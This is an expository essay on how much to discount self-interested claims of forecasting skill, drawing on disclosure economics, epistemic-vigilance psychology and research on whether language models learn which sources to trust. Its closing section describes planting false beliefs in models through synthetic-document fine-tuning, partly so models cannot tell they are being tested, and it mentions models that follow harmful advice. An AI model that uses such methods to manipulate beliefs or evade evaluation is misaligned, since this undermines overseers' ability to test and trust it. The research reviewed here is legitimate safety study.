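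In practice, speakers reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender, and the models mostly stated the true value plus their own bias. Their messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. People in laboratory experiments often reveal too much as well. A reader who ignored every claim from an interested party would therefore lose some information. A reader who knew the bias could subtract it, but the reader of an advertisement usually doesn't know how large it is.

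Lying also tends to have drawbacks for the liar, such as the risk of exposure or the effort of faking records. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that nearly all senders then exaggerate, and that receivers expect this and discount the claims. Claims come closer to the truth as these drawbacks grow, but at the top of the scale, senders of different quality all make the same maximum claim. If forecasting works this way, superlatives are the least useful claims for identifying the best forecasters, and a forecaster with a real chance of being audited deserves a smaller discount even before any audit takes place.

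### When the forecaster could have shown the record

A forecaster who publishes a percentage but no list of forecasts has withheld the evidence for the claim. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why withholding can be a bad sign. Suppose a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples and can state the number on the label, but can't lie about it. If the seller writes "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst, sellers do best by disclosing the exact number.

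This reasoning applies only to statements that someone can check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which can't be checked because it is unclear what "best" means. He argues that when checking is free, buyers should treat a seller who won't guarantee a claim as having said nothing. By this standard, readers should treat a forecaster who claims to be "90% accurate" without listing the forecasts as having said nothing, and should count that against the forecaster if the list would have been easy to publish.

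Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide data but not falsify it. If the buyer has time for only a few pieces of data, the salesman presents the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, if a forecaster made 200 predictions and lists the best 40, a reader should assume that the other 160 went no better than the weakest one on the list.

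Both results depend on strong assumptions. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. A reader often can't tell whether a forecaster made 40 predictions or 400, or whether a complete record exists at all. Skilled forecasters may also stay silent for innocent reasons, such as a contract that makes their forecasts a client's property. So a missing record should lower a reader's confidence, but rarely to zero.

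A reader can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much a published list of forecasts should matter. Suppose that, among forecasters who advertise 90% accuracy, half of the skilled and a tenth of the unskilled publish every forecast. Based on the claim alone, the probability that the forecaster is skilled was 18%. Finding no list lowers this to 11%, while finding one raises it to 53%, even before the reader checks any entries. If confidentiality is so common that only a fifth of the skilled publish, a missing list lowers the probability only from 18% to 16%.

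Announcing good news can count against a forecaster. In a model by economists including To (2005), the weakest of those with good news gain the most from announcing it, so anyone who announces it risks looking mediocre. If 20% of skilled forecasters and 40% of unskilled ones boasted, a boast would lower the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 10% to about 5%. Forecasters can avoid this problem by having someone else report the news.

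### Is it fair to consider motive?

Discounting a claim because its author profits from it can look like a fallacy. Many textbooks list it as one, the circumstantial *ad hominem*, on the grounds that a person's motives don't affect whether their argument is sound. For example, a proof of a theorem is no less valid if its author wrote it to win a prize.

David Hitchcock's *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* argues that there is no such fallacy. In his view, someone who casts doubt on a claim that others are asked to take on a person's word is responding to a statement, not an argument. "We are right 90% of the time", with no list of forecasts attached, is such a statement. The reader has only the forecaster's word and no reasoning to examine, so it matters whether the forecaster would say the same thing if it were false.

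Motive matters less when the listener has other evidence. Oaksford and Hahn describe someone who is undecided about an investment and hears it recommended by an adviser who seems almost perfectly reliable. The listener should become 99.5% confident, then drop to 75% on learning that the adviser has only a 50% chance of being reliable. Someone who was already 80% sure that quitting smoking is wise should reach 99.9% on hearing it from a doctor, and drop only to 92% on learning that the doctor smokes.

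When the record is complete, a reader can judge the claim without considering motive. Anyone could repeat Gilbert's arithmetic on Finley's tornado forecasts and get the same answer, whatever either man hoped to gain. Motive still helps a reader decide what to check. A forecaster with something to sell may have left out bad forecasts or chosen easy questions, and repeating the arithmetic on an incomplete list won't reveal either.

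The objection is stronger as a warning about how people use a speaker's motives to judge a claim. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognize that it is irrelevant. A reader who dislikes gambling, for example, might mistake that dislike for caution about prediction markets. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, finds no logical mistake in doubting a speaker's good faith as long as the doubt is presumptive and provisional. A reader who applied this to a forecaster's claim would base the discount on how often similar claims fail and drop it when better evidence arrives.

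Discounting unverified claims does disadvantage honest experts. In the first example, 80 of the 440 forecasters who advertise are skilled, and a careful reader gives each of them only an 18% chance of being skilled. Believing all 440 would be fairer to those 80, but the reader would be wrong about the other 360. The experts can fix this more easily than the reader can, because they can offer evidence that would be expensive for an unskilled forecaster to imitate. Grossman points out that a carmaker who can't easily prove how well a car is built can still promise to pay if it breaks down. A forecaster could likewise promise refunds if the next year's forecasts score worse than the base rate. For newcomers, who have no record yet, 18% is a reasonable starting estimate.

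### What makes a discount appropriate

A discount is appropriate when the reader's confidence matches how often similar claims, from similar sources and with similar backing, turn out to reflect real skill. In the worked example, that confidence is 18% for the claim alone and 64% after the audit. A reader who takes the claim at face value accepts the advertisement as proof of skill. Dismissing the claim leaves the estimate at its initial 10%, which is right only if skilled and unskilled forecasters are equally likely to make the claim.

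Discernment requires believing the audited record more than the bare claim. A reader who answers 18% to both can look careful, but is showing blanket scepticism, which lowers belief in good and bad claims alike.

In practice, nobody knows what share of unskilled forecasters advertise their accuracy, so estimates of 15% and 25% may both be defensible. Giving an advertisement the same weight as an independent audit is much harder to defend, as is becoming more confident each time another website repeats the same figure.

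## What does the theory of epistemic vigilance predict?

People trust some speakers more than others, though hardly anyone calculates a likelihood ratio before deciding whether to believe an advertisement. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for judging whom to trust, which evolved along with communication.

Sperber and colleagues argue that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to have some effect on the listener, which a false statement may achieve as well as a true one. If speakers could mislead people whenever it suited them, listening would stop being worth the effort, and speaking would become pointless too. Since people talk constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners filter what they hear well enough for both sides to benefit. They compare this to walking down a crowded street,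 where people trust strangers not to bump into them but also watch where everyone is going, usually without noticing that they do it.

The inference isn't conclusive. Communication might also survive because speakers and listeners mostly want the same thing, as when parents teach their children. Sperber and colleagues describe several of their assumptions as "rather speculative".

### Judging the speaker and the message

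A reliable speaker must know the facts (competence) and intend to share them (benevolence). Sperber and colleagues consider dishonesty the bigger problem, because other people are mistaken about as often as we are. Claims of forecasting skill are unusual because the speaker's competence is itself in doubt. A forecaster who has had a lucky run can sincerely believe in a skill they don't have.

Trust should also depend on the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom people can generally trust about Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, so people often fall back on a general impression, which they form quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect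 agreement).

Listeners also check whether a message fits what they already know. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. This check takes little effort, because understanding the sentence already brings the relevant beliefs to mind, but it only works if the listener has relevant beliefs. Most people know enough about gambling to doubt a claim that $35 became $2 million. Far fewer know what Brier score to expect. Those who don't can't check Polymarket's 0.0581 against what they know, so they have to rely on their opinion of the source.

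Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has since argued that people are less gullible than many psychologists suppose. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he disputes the idea that humans are natural conformists, eager to follow prestigious leaders. He argues that people tend to reject messages that clash with their beliefs, and he calls this "open vigilance" because a good argument or a trusted source can still change their minds.

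Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes a passage from *Not Born Yesterday* in which Mercier addresses advertising, an apparent counterexample to the theory. He argues that many brands of soda or toothpaste are practically identical, so an appealing advertisement can shift sales without fooling anyone. The reviewer accepts this but points out that manipulators can exploit the same responsiveness. Forecasters may differ much more than sodas do, and a subscriber who chooses badly can lose money, so if Mercier is right, subscribers should be fairly hard to fool. Someone who only glances at a forecaster's advertisement has less reason to be careful.

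### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people believe a statement as they understand it and can doubt it only afterwards. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) trace this idea to Spinoza, and attribute to Descartes the opposing idea that people can understand a statement without taking a view on it. They imagine a library that tags every novel and leaves non-fiction untagged. The librarian will mistake a new novel for non-fiction until someone has read and tagged it. If the mind tags false statements in the same way, interrupting the tagging should leave people believing false statements but should not make them doubt true ones.

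To test this, Gilbert and colleagues showed 35 students 28 statements that supposedly defined Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were in fact invented. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible. Afterwards, the students had to say which statements were true.

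| | Correctly identified, no interruption | Correctly identified, interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 55% | 58% |
| False statements | 55% | 35% |

The interruption affected only the false statements. Students mistook 33% of the interrupted ones for true, compared with 21% of the uninterrupted ones. A general habit of guessing "true" doesn't seem to explain this, because when students misjudged statements they had never seen, they called them false more often than true. But each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the result for those rests on only about 70 answers.

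Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, found the same pattern with higher stakes. Participants read crime reports containing statements labelled as false, then recommended a prison sentence. Those who also had to watch for a particular digit on the screen recommended nearly twice as long a sentence when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they excused it. Undistracted participants recommended about seven years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and about six when they excused it.

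Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody has any use for the information that a twyrin is not a doctor. They cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, who used a similar method with statements such as "Patrick is a good father". Learning that this is false tells people a lot about Patrick, and the automatic acceptance disappeared. This weakens Gilbert's general conclusion, but it may still hold when people have little use for knowing that a claim is false. Someone deciding whom to pay for forecasts can use that knowledge, but someone who comes across "94% accurate" while reading about something else can't do much with it, and may remember the figure but not any doubts about it.

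### Believing by default

Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious, and that the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to them. He once regarded this as lazy thinking but now considers it sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would be impossible if everyone had to verify everything.

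Levine's main evidence comes from experiments in which participants watch people speak and try to tell the truths from the lies. *When to believe lies* reports an average accuracy of 54% over hundreds of such studies, when guessing would give 50%. The participants knew that some speakers were lying, but they still leaned towards belief, so they did better on the honest messages than on the lies. In Levine's own first experiment, even the participants he had made highly suspicious leaned towards belief.

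The 54% figure is weaker evidence against Sperber's theory than it may seem, because Sperber and colleagues agree that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behavior. They think researchers should study how trust varies with the topic and the speaker's motives. Both theories also allow that people can be suspicious of an obvious salesman, since Levine lists a motive for lying as a possible trigger of suspicion.

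Levine would expect most readers not to wonder about the motive when nothing draws attention to it, as when a news story repeats a founder's figure without mentioning that he sells subscriptions. Sperber and colleagues would instead expect readers to keep monitoring at a low level, and they ask how people could notice a reason for suspicion if they weren't already watching for one. This disagreement would be hard to settle by experiment, because monitoring too faint to notice looks much like no monitoring.

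### What happens to confident speakers who turn out to be wrong

People who advertise their forecasting skill rarely sound unsure of it. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested whether confidence protects a speaker's credibility after a mistake. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

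The participants seem to have been judging the witnesses' calibration. In further experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which of two opposing witnesses people believed. This kind of judgment apparently takes time to develop. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults penalized poorly calibrated speakers, while five- and six-year-olds considered only the speakers' confidence and accuracy.

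Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest that confidence persuades because a confident speaker has more to lose by being wrong. Listeners lose this reason to believe the speaker if nobody checks the claim. Van der Weele and Schwardmann, in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, found that people became more confident in themselves when they could profit from persuading others, and that the added confidence helped them persuade. The listeners were less vigilant than Mercier's account would suggest. A start-up whose forecasts nobody will score is in a similar position, and its founder may well believe its claims of skill.

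### A formula for allowing for motives

To make predictions with numbers, the theory needs a rule for combining a speaker's intentions with what the speaker stands to gain. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, supply one. They assume that the speaker cares about some mixture of the listener's reward and their own:

R = λ · R(listener) + (1 − λ) · R(speaker)

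Here λ stands for benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). Both rewards depend on what the listener does after hearing the advice.

The speaker imagines a naive listener who takes advice at face value, predicts what that listener would do after each possible message, and tends to choose the message that leads to the highest R. The probability of choosing a message is proportional to e^(β × expected R), where β is the strength of this tendency. At β = 0 the speaker picks messages at random, and at high values the speaker almost always picks the best one.

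A vigilant listener uses a rough idea of what the speaker wants to estimate how likely the speaker would be to give this advice if it were good, and how likely if it were bad. The listener then combines the two estimates using Bayes' rule to judge how likely the advice is to be good.

Suppose an adviser recommends forecasting service A over service B. The reader knows that one of them is accurate but not which, so they start with a 50% probability that it is A. Choosing the accurate service is worth 1 to the reader, and choosing the other is worth 0. The adviser knows which service is accurate, gets a commission worth 1 if the reader chooses A, and has a β of 3.

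If A is accurate, recommending it gives an R of 1 and recommending B gives 0, whatever λ is, so the adviser will recommend A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%. If B is accurate, recommending A gives 1 − λ (the commission) and recommending B gives λ (the reader's benefit). A fairly selfish adviser with λ = 0.2 gets 0.8 from recommending A and 0.2 from recommending B, and will recommend A 86% of the time. The reader's confidence in A should then be 95/(95 + 86), or about 53%, so the advice is nearly worthless. With λ = 0.8, the adviser would wrongly recommend A only 14% of the time, and the reader's confidence should be 87%.

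| | No commission | Commission on A | Commission on A, paid only if A is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish adviser (λ = 0.2) | 65% | 53% | 73% |
| Benevolent adviser (λ = 0.8) | 92% | 87% | 92% |

The commission lowers the reader's confidence in the selfish adviser by twelve points, but in the benevolent one by only five. In the last column, where the adviser's interests match the reader's, a selfish adviser is more believable if they have something to gain.

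People's judgments follow much the same pattern. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, Oktar and colleagues (2025) asked 626 American adults to imagine being recommended a credit card, being recommended a house by an estate agent, or being prescribed a drug by a doctor. In the credit-card version, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants believed the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when the adviser cared about them. The formula's predictions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with the average answers.

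But a much cruder rule did just as well. Subtracting the speaker's gain from their benevolence explained 31.9% of the variation in individual answers, compared with 31.7% for the formula. To distinguish the rule from the formula, Oktar and colleagues ran a second experiment with 555 people, in which the speaker's gain was also good news for the listener. In the credit-card version, for example, the speaker and listener split the bonus. Bigger bonuses now made people more trusting, as the formula predicts and the subtraction rule does not. Someone could match both results by subtracting the gain in one situation and adding it in the other, but they would have to recognize which situation they were in.

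These experiments probably show people at their most vigilant. Participants knew the exact bonus and rated all sixteen combinations of speaker and bonus, so they could hardly overlook the incentive. In the second experiment, Oktar and colleagues also explained how the rewards were linked and excluded 83 people who did not understand. Readers of a forecaster's website, by contrast, have to notice the incentive themselves.

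### Predictions for claims of forecasting skill

A vigilant reader should discount a claim more when its author gains more from being believed. In the example, quadrupling the commission lowers the reader's confidence in even the benevolent adviser from 87% to 66%. This applies to gains that don't depend on accuracy, such as subscription fees that customers pay whether the forecasts are good or bad. A forecaster who refunds customers after a bad year is closer to the last column of the table, so the reader should discount that forecaster's claims less.

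Even a large gain to the speaker should only make a claim uninformative. As the commission grows, confidence in the selfish adviser's recommendation falls towards the 50% the reader started with, but not below it. People sometimes discount a claim more than this. In the 2024 experiment by Oktar and colleagues, with 77 participants, ratings of a card that a stranger recommended fell below neutral, as if the bonus were evidence that the card was bad.

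Readers should discount a claim of forecasting skill less when they can check the forecasts. Sperber and colleagues note that a logical proof is believable even from an untrustworthy source, and the same is nearly true of a complete list of dated forecasts. Readers who never look at the list have more reason to believe the claim only if the author thinks somebody else might look.

That depends on what the author would lose by being caught. Oktar's formula has no penalty for misleading people, but one is easy to add. If the selfish adviser always had to give back the commission after a bad recommendation, the reader's confidence would be 73%, as in the last column. If the adviser were caught only one time in ten, it would be 54%, barely more than with no penalty. Rare audits therefore make much difference only if the consequences are severe. For prominent forecasters they may be mild, since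 people still repeat Kurzweil's 86% years after outsiders scored his predictions much lower.

A vigilant reader should also trust some statements by the same author more than others. Kalshi gains if readers believe that it beats Wall Street, but gains little from misleading them about the date of the next inflation report. The company is equally benevolent in both cases, so the difference in trust should come from the difference in what it gains. A reader who also doubted the date would be showing blanket scepticism.

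A claim that is unflattering to its author deserves extra trust. If the selfish adviser recommends B and gives up the commission on A, the reader should be 75% confident in B, compared with 53% confident in A when the adviser recommends A. By this reasoning, readers in 2024 had good grounds to believe Halawi and colleagues' report that their AI system forecast slightly worse than the human crowd.

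All of these predictions concern motive, and the formula assumes that the adviser knows which service is accurate. But forecasters often don't know how good they are, so a reader who correctly judges a forecaster to be honest still needs to allow for luck and a badly chosen test.

### Do the predictions carry over to language models?

The evolutionary argument gives little reason to expect vigilance in a language model. A person who believes a bad forecaster can lose money, but the model loses nothing. Pretraining rewards it for predicting the next word, so if a thousand web pages repeat that Kurzweil was right 86% of the time, the model does better by learning to produce that number, whether or not it is true. During fine-tuning, developers could penalize answers that accept bad claims. But Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*,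 observe that training tends to prioritize following instructions and satisfying users.

On the other hand, models learn from text that vigilant people wrote, including hostile product reviews, cross-examinations of witnesses, and news stories that say a company "claims" something rather than "reports" it. To predict how a sceptical reviewer will respond to a sales pitch, a model needs at least a rough grasp of motives, but it may not use that grasp. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found that leading models could tell helpful advice from harmful advice when asked to rate it, but often followed the harmful advice.

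Levine's reasoning might apply to models too. If most statements in the training text are honest, a model that tends to accept claims will usually be right and will err mainly on the minority whose authors profit from being believed, such as advertisements for forecasting skill.

Oktar's formula applies more easily to language models than any account of how people became vigilant, because it describes what a listener ought to conclude from an adviser's motives. The selfish adviser's recommendation is worth 53% whether a person or a machine hears it. The formula is therefore a reasonable standard for judging models, but it gives no reason to expect that they will meet it.

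Models may also pick up the weaknesses of human vigilance. Sperber and colleagues think vigilance works best face to face, where people readily notice that two speakers are repeating the same rumor. They think it works much less well on reputations that spread through a whole population. People often accept such reputations only because everyone else seems to, and the reputations can grow far beyond what anyone would have concluded from direct experience. Forecasters' reputations mostly spread this way, as Polymarket's 94% figure did. A model trained on several pages repeating such a figure has no easy way to detect that they share a source unless one of the writers mentions it.

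## Do models learn from training text which sources to believe?

A language model first meets most claims about forecasters in pretraining, when its only task is to predict the next word. Each word adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose a forecaster's website contains the sentence "Our forecasts are right 90% of the time". If the model gave "90" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. If it gave "90" only 0.2 and put most of the rest on more believable numbers, the penalty is 1.61. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty, so the model gets better at continuing the claim as the forecaster would, which it can do without treating the claim as true.

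Identifying truthful authors can still help a model predict text. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that truthful authors have features in common, as do untruthful ones, which would let a model tell them apart. The researchers could predict from a model's internal activity, before it answered, whether its answer would be truthful. They also found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about other topics. A model that distinguishes authors this way might well recognize a forecaster's sales page as promotion, but while predicting that page, it would only assign a higher probability to flattering numbers. The user benefits only if the model later answers questions as more careful authors would.

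When texts disagree, a model trained only to predict them favours the truth only modestly, and sometimes not at all. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the model gave it 49%, no better than copying. Models with up to three billion parameters showed the same contrast. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. The one exception was a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication,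 for which the model still slightly favoured the correct solution.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those. But if the result carries over, commercial models would be less likely to discount Kurzweil's self-published figure of 86%, because it is consistent while the outside graders' corrections are scattered.

### The claim, or the fact that someone made it

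A model trained on the sentence "X's forecasts are 90% accurate" from X's website could learn that X is 90% accurate, or that X claims to be. That X claims this is true even if the claim is false, and a model that has learned it can discount the claim when a user asks about X. If the model has stored only the accuracy figure, it has no record of who made the claim or what they stood to gain.

Copies of a claim that omit its source push a model towards stating the claim as fact. A biography might mention that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions came true, and a news story might describe Polymarket as 94% accurate without saying who did the analysis. A model predicts the text of such pages best by expecting the figure to be stated as fact. If 700 of the 1,000 pages that give a figure leave out the source, a model that reproduced those proportions would state the figure as fact 70% of the time.

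This argument is based on how training works, and it is hard to find an experiment that tests it by varying how many copies keep the attribution. Several come close by measuring whether a model relies on a statement it has read or merely remembers it.

### Learning to trust a tag

The idea that models learn which sources are reliable comes largely from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an openly available language model, and a set of facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced the people's names with invented aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that represents the source.

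In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model was trained on definitions of aliases, each marked with one of two tags, and on questions and answers about those aliases. The definitions and the questions were in separate training texts, so the model had to connect them itself. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. For example, if one said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with the answers, so one might say that abc was Socrates when the answers described someone who had lived in the UK.

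In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags and no questions. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked it about the new aliases, it answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag, so it had internalized those definitions more. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. Since the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned to treat them differently in the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, though the training wasn't designed to do that.

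The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well. It apparently retained the unreliable ones but relied on them less, which is roughly how a reader should treat forecasters' claims about their own skill. But it didn't ignore them completely, because in the first stage it answered slightly worse about an alias with an unreliable definition than about one with no definition. By analogy, a model that had learned that a forecaster exaggerates might still slightly overestimate that forecaster's skill.

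Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested tags that were right only some of the time. When a tag was right half the time, it made no difference. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other wrong 95% of the time, the model internalized false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the answers in its training text contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. Similarly, a model might believe a false claim from a forecaster with a good reputation despite evidence against it.

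The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. Larger models have learned more facts about famous people, so they can more easily detect when a definition conflicts with the answers. The effect also appeared in three other families of language model and, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so it isn't specific to Pythia. But it depended on word order. When questions asked directly for the person's name, the effect appeared only if that name came last in the definition.

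### Why would a model learn this way?

Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for preferring one tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss three possible explanations for the preference, and all three could be partly right.

The first explanation concerns a training example's gradient, which is the change to the parameters that would most quickly improve the model's prediction of that example. If the gradients of a definition and of a question about the same alias point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. After the first stage, the gradients of new definitions aligned more closely with those of their questions when the definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. Training in small batches is known to favor this kind of alignment, and the preference for the reliable tag weakened as the batches grew, practically disappearing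 when each batch contained nearly all the data. But the model also did worse at everything with large batches, so the batch-size result is weak support for this explanation.

Another possibility is that the model stores definitions with different tags in different places and learns to retrieve only the useful ones. If so, its internal activity while answering might show which tag an alias came with. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the tag from that activity, and the classifier failed. The model may still retrieve only from where it stores reliable definitions, but it probably doesn't retrieve the source and then use it to assess the definition. For a forecaster's claim about their own skill, this would mean that any discounting happens during training. The model might give the claim little weight without being able to identify who made it.

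The third explanation is that the tags came to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this explanation helpful but doubt that anyone could have used it to predict the results. They also tried the words "is" and "isn't" as tags, without the first stage. The model internalized the "is" statements better than the "isn't" statements when the researchers asked whom an alias stood for, but not when they asked about details such as the country where the person had lived. So even a plain denial did not reliably stop the model from using the denied claim. A page saying that Kurzweil was *not* 86% accurate might have a similarly inconsistent effect.

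One result fits none of these explanations well. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unreliable one, by a wider margin than before, but it did best with a tag it had never seen. They could not explain this, and in a version that combined the two stages, the model did best with the reliable tag. If the unexplained result applied to forecasters, a model would internalize the claims of an unknown start-up more than those of a firm with an excellent record. A reader who knows how few newcomers turn out to be skilled should give the firm's claims more weight.

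The experiment gave the model far more evidence about which sources to believe than the web would. The answers showed that the unreliable tag was unreliable every time it appeared, whereas most forecasters' claims are never checked. A model can at least learn from what Kurzweil's critics have written, but the only pages about a typical start-up's accuracy may be its own and those that repeat its claims.

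### Agreement with the majority

Real training text has no labels showing which sources are right. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Formality is Favored* that models use agreement with other texts instead. They wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, giving each person one birth date, university and employer in one writing style and different ones in another. They then fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both sets and checked which details it assigned higher probability.

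| Comparison | How often the model preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper style or novel | 64% |
| Newspaper style or social media | 61% |
| Good spelling or bad spelling | 60% |
| Newspaper style or scientific report | 50% |

The preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size. This is mildly worrying when models judge claims of forecasting skill, because press releases usually resemble news stories and have few spelling mistakes.

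To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues began some of the biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. They made one group of newspapers agree with most of the other biographies and another group disagree. For new people, about whom there was no majority version, the model preferred details from the newspapers that had agreed with the majority. It also learned to distinguish issues of a single newspaper by whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. When Li and colleagues made the novels agree with the majority nine times as often as the newspapers, the model preferred the novels.

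Copies of a claim also agree with each other. If a hundred sites repeat a forecaster's figure and one auditor disputes it, a standard based on agreement would rate the forecaster reliable and the auditor unreliable. Repetition within a prompt can have a similar effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that it can reverse a model's preference for more credible sources.

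The position of the source's name may matter too. When Li and colleagues put the newspaper's name at the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. A model processes text from left to right, so it has already predicted a claim by the time it reaches "according to the company" at the end of the sentence.

These biographies were all synthetic, but models already in use seem to have learned the reputations of real sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text treat some news outlets as more credible than others, and that their preferences correlate with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades the press. The study covers only eight outlets, and people dispute the website's ratings. People also write far more about which newspapers to trust than about which forecasting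 start-ups to trust.

### Planting false facts

If enough pages state a forecaster's figure as fact, a model trained on them may treat it like any other fact. Safety researchers have studied how this happens because they sometimes want to plant a false belief in a model, for instance to see how it behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, they have one model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume a false claim is true, then train another model on them.

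Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They mostly used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, teaching it one false fact at a time by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. One of these facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F.

They measured depth of belief in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the fact without a reminder, for example when writing software for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance. Second, they tested whether the model kept the belief under pressure. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Third, they tested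 whether the model's internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. In the strictest version of this test, they trained classifiers to tell planted falsehoods from truths using a smaller model's internal activity.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, and the classifiers could not detect any of these |
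| Event within the training period | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold, and the classifiers missed three out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly took hold, but the classifiers could detect it |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny, and the classifiers could detect it |

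The model with the false belief about gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. The probability that the original model gave a false fact predicted fairly well how strongly the fact would take hold.

Most claims of forecasting skill belong near the top of this table. The claim that Kalshi beat the consensus on inflation by 40% doesn't contradict anything a model would have learned from other sources, and a figure of 20% or 60% wouldn't either. The claim that $35 became $2 million is less plausible, so a model might be less likely to accept it.

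Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and found that having it think for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) made almost no difference to whether it believed them. In one case, the model recalled that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Asking a model to think carefully about a forecaster's accuracy may therefore do little good if the model already believes the forecaster's figure.

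More reassuringly, the false facts typically began to take hold only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, in a training run devoted to a single fact. An obscure start-up's press release appears on far fewer pages, scattered through the rest of the training text. A famous figure's claims might appear in that many documents, though nobody has shown that the same threshold applies in pretraining.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of variety by training a model on 40,000 documents that were either paraphrases of one description or many different kinds of document. Both versions of the model answered direct questions about the false fact similarly, but the one trained on the varied documents was much more likely to use it in other tasks. If forecasting claims work the same way, a figure that spreads into biographies, interviews and forum posts will influence a model's advice more than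 the same press release copied word for word.

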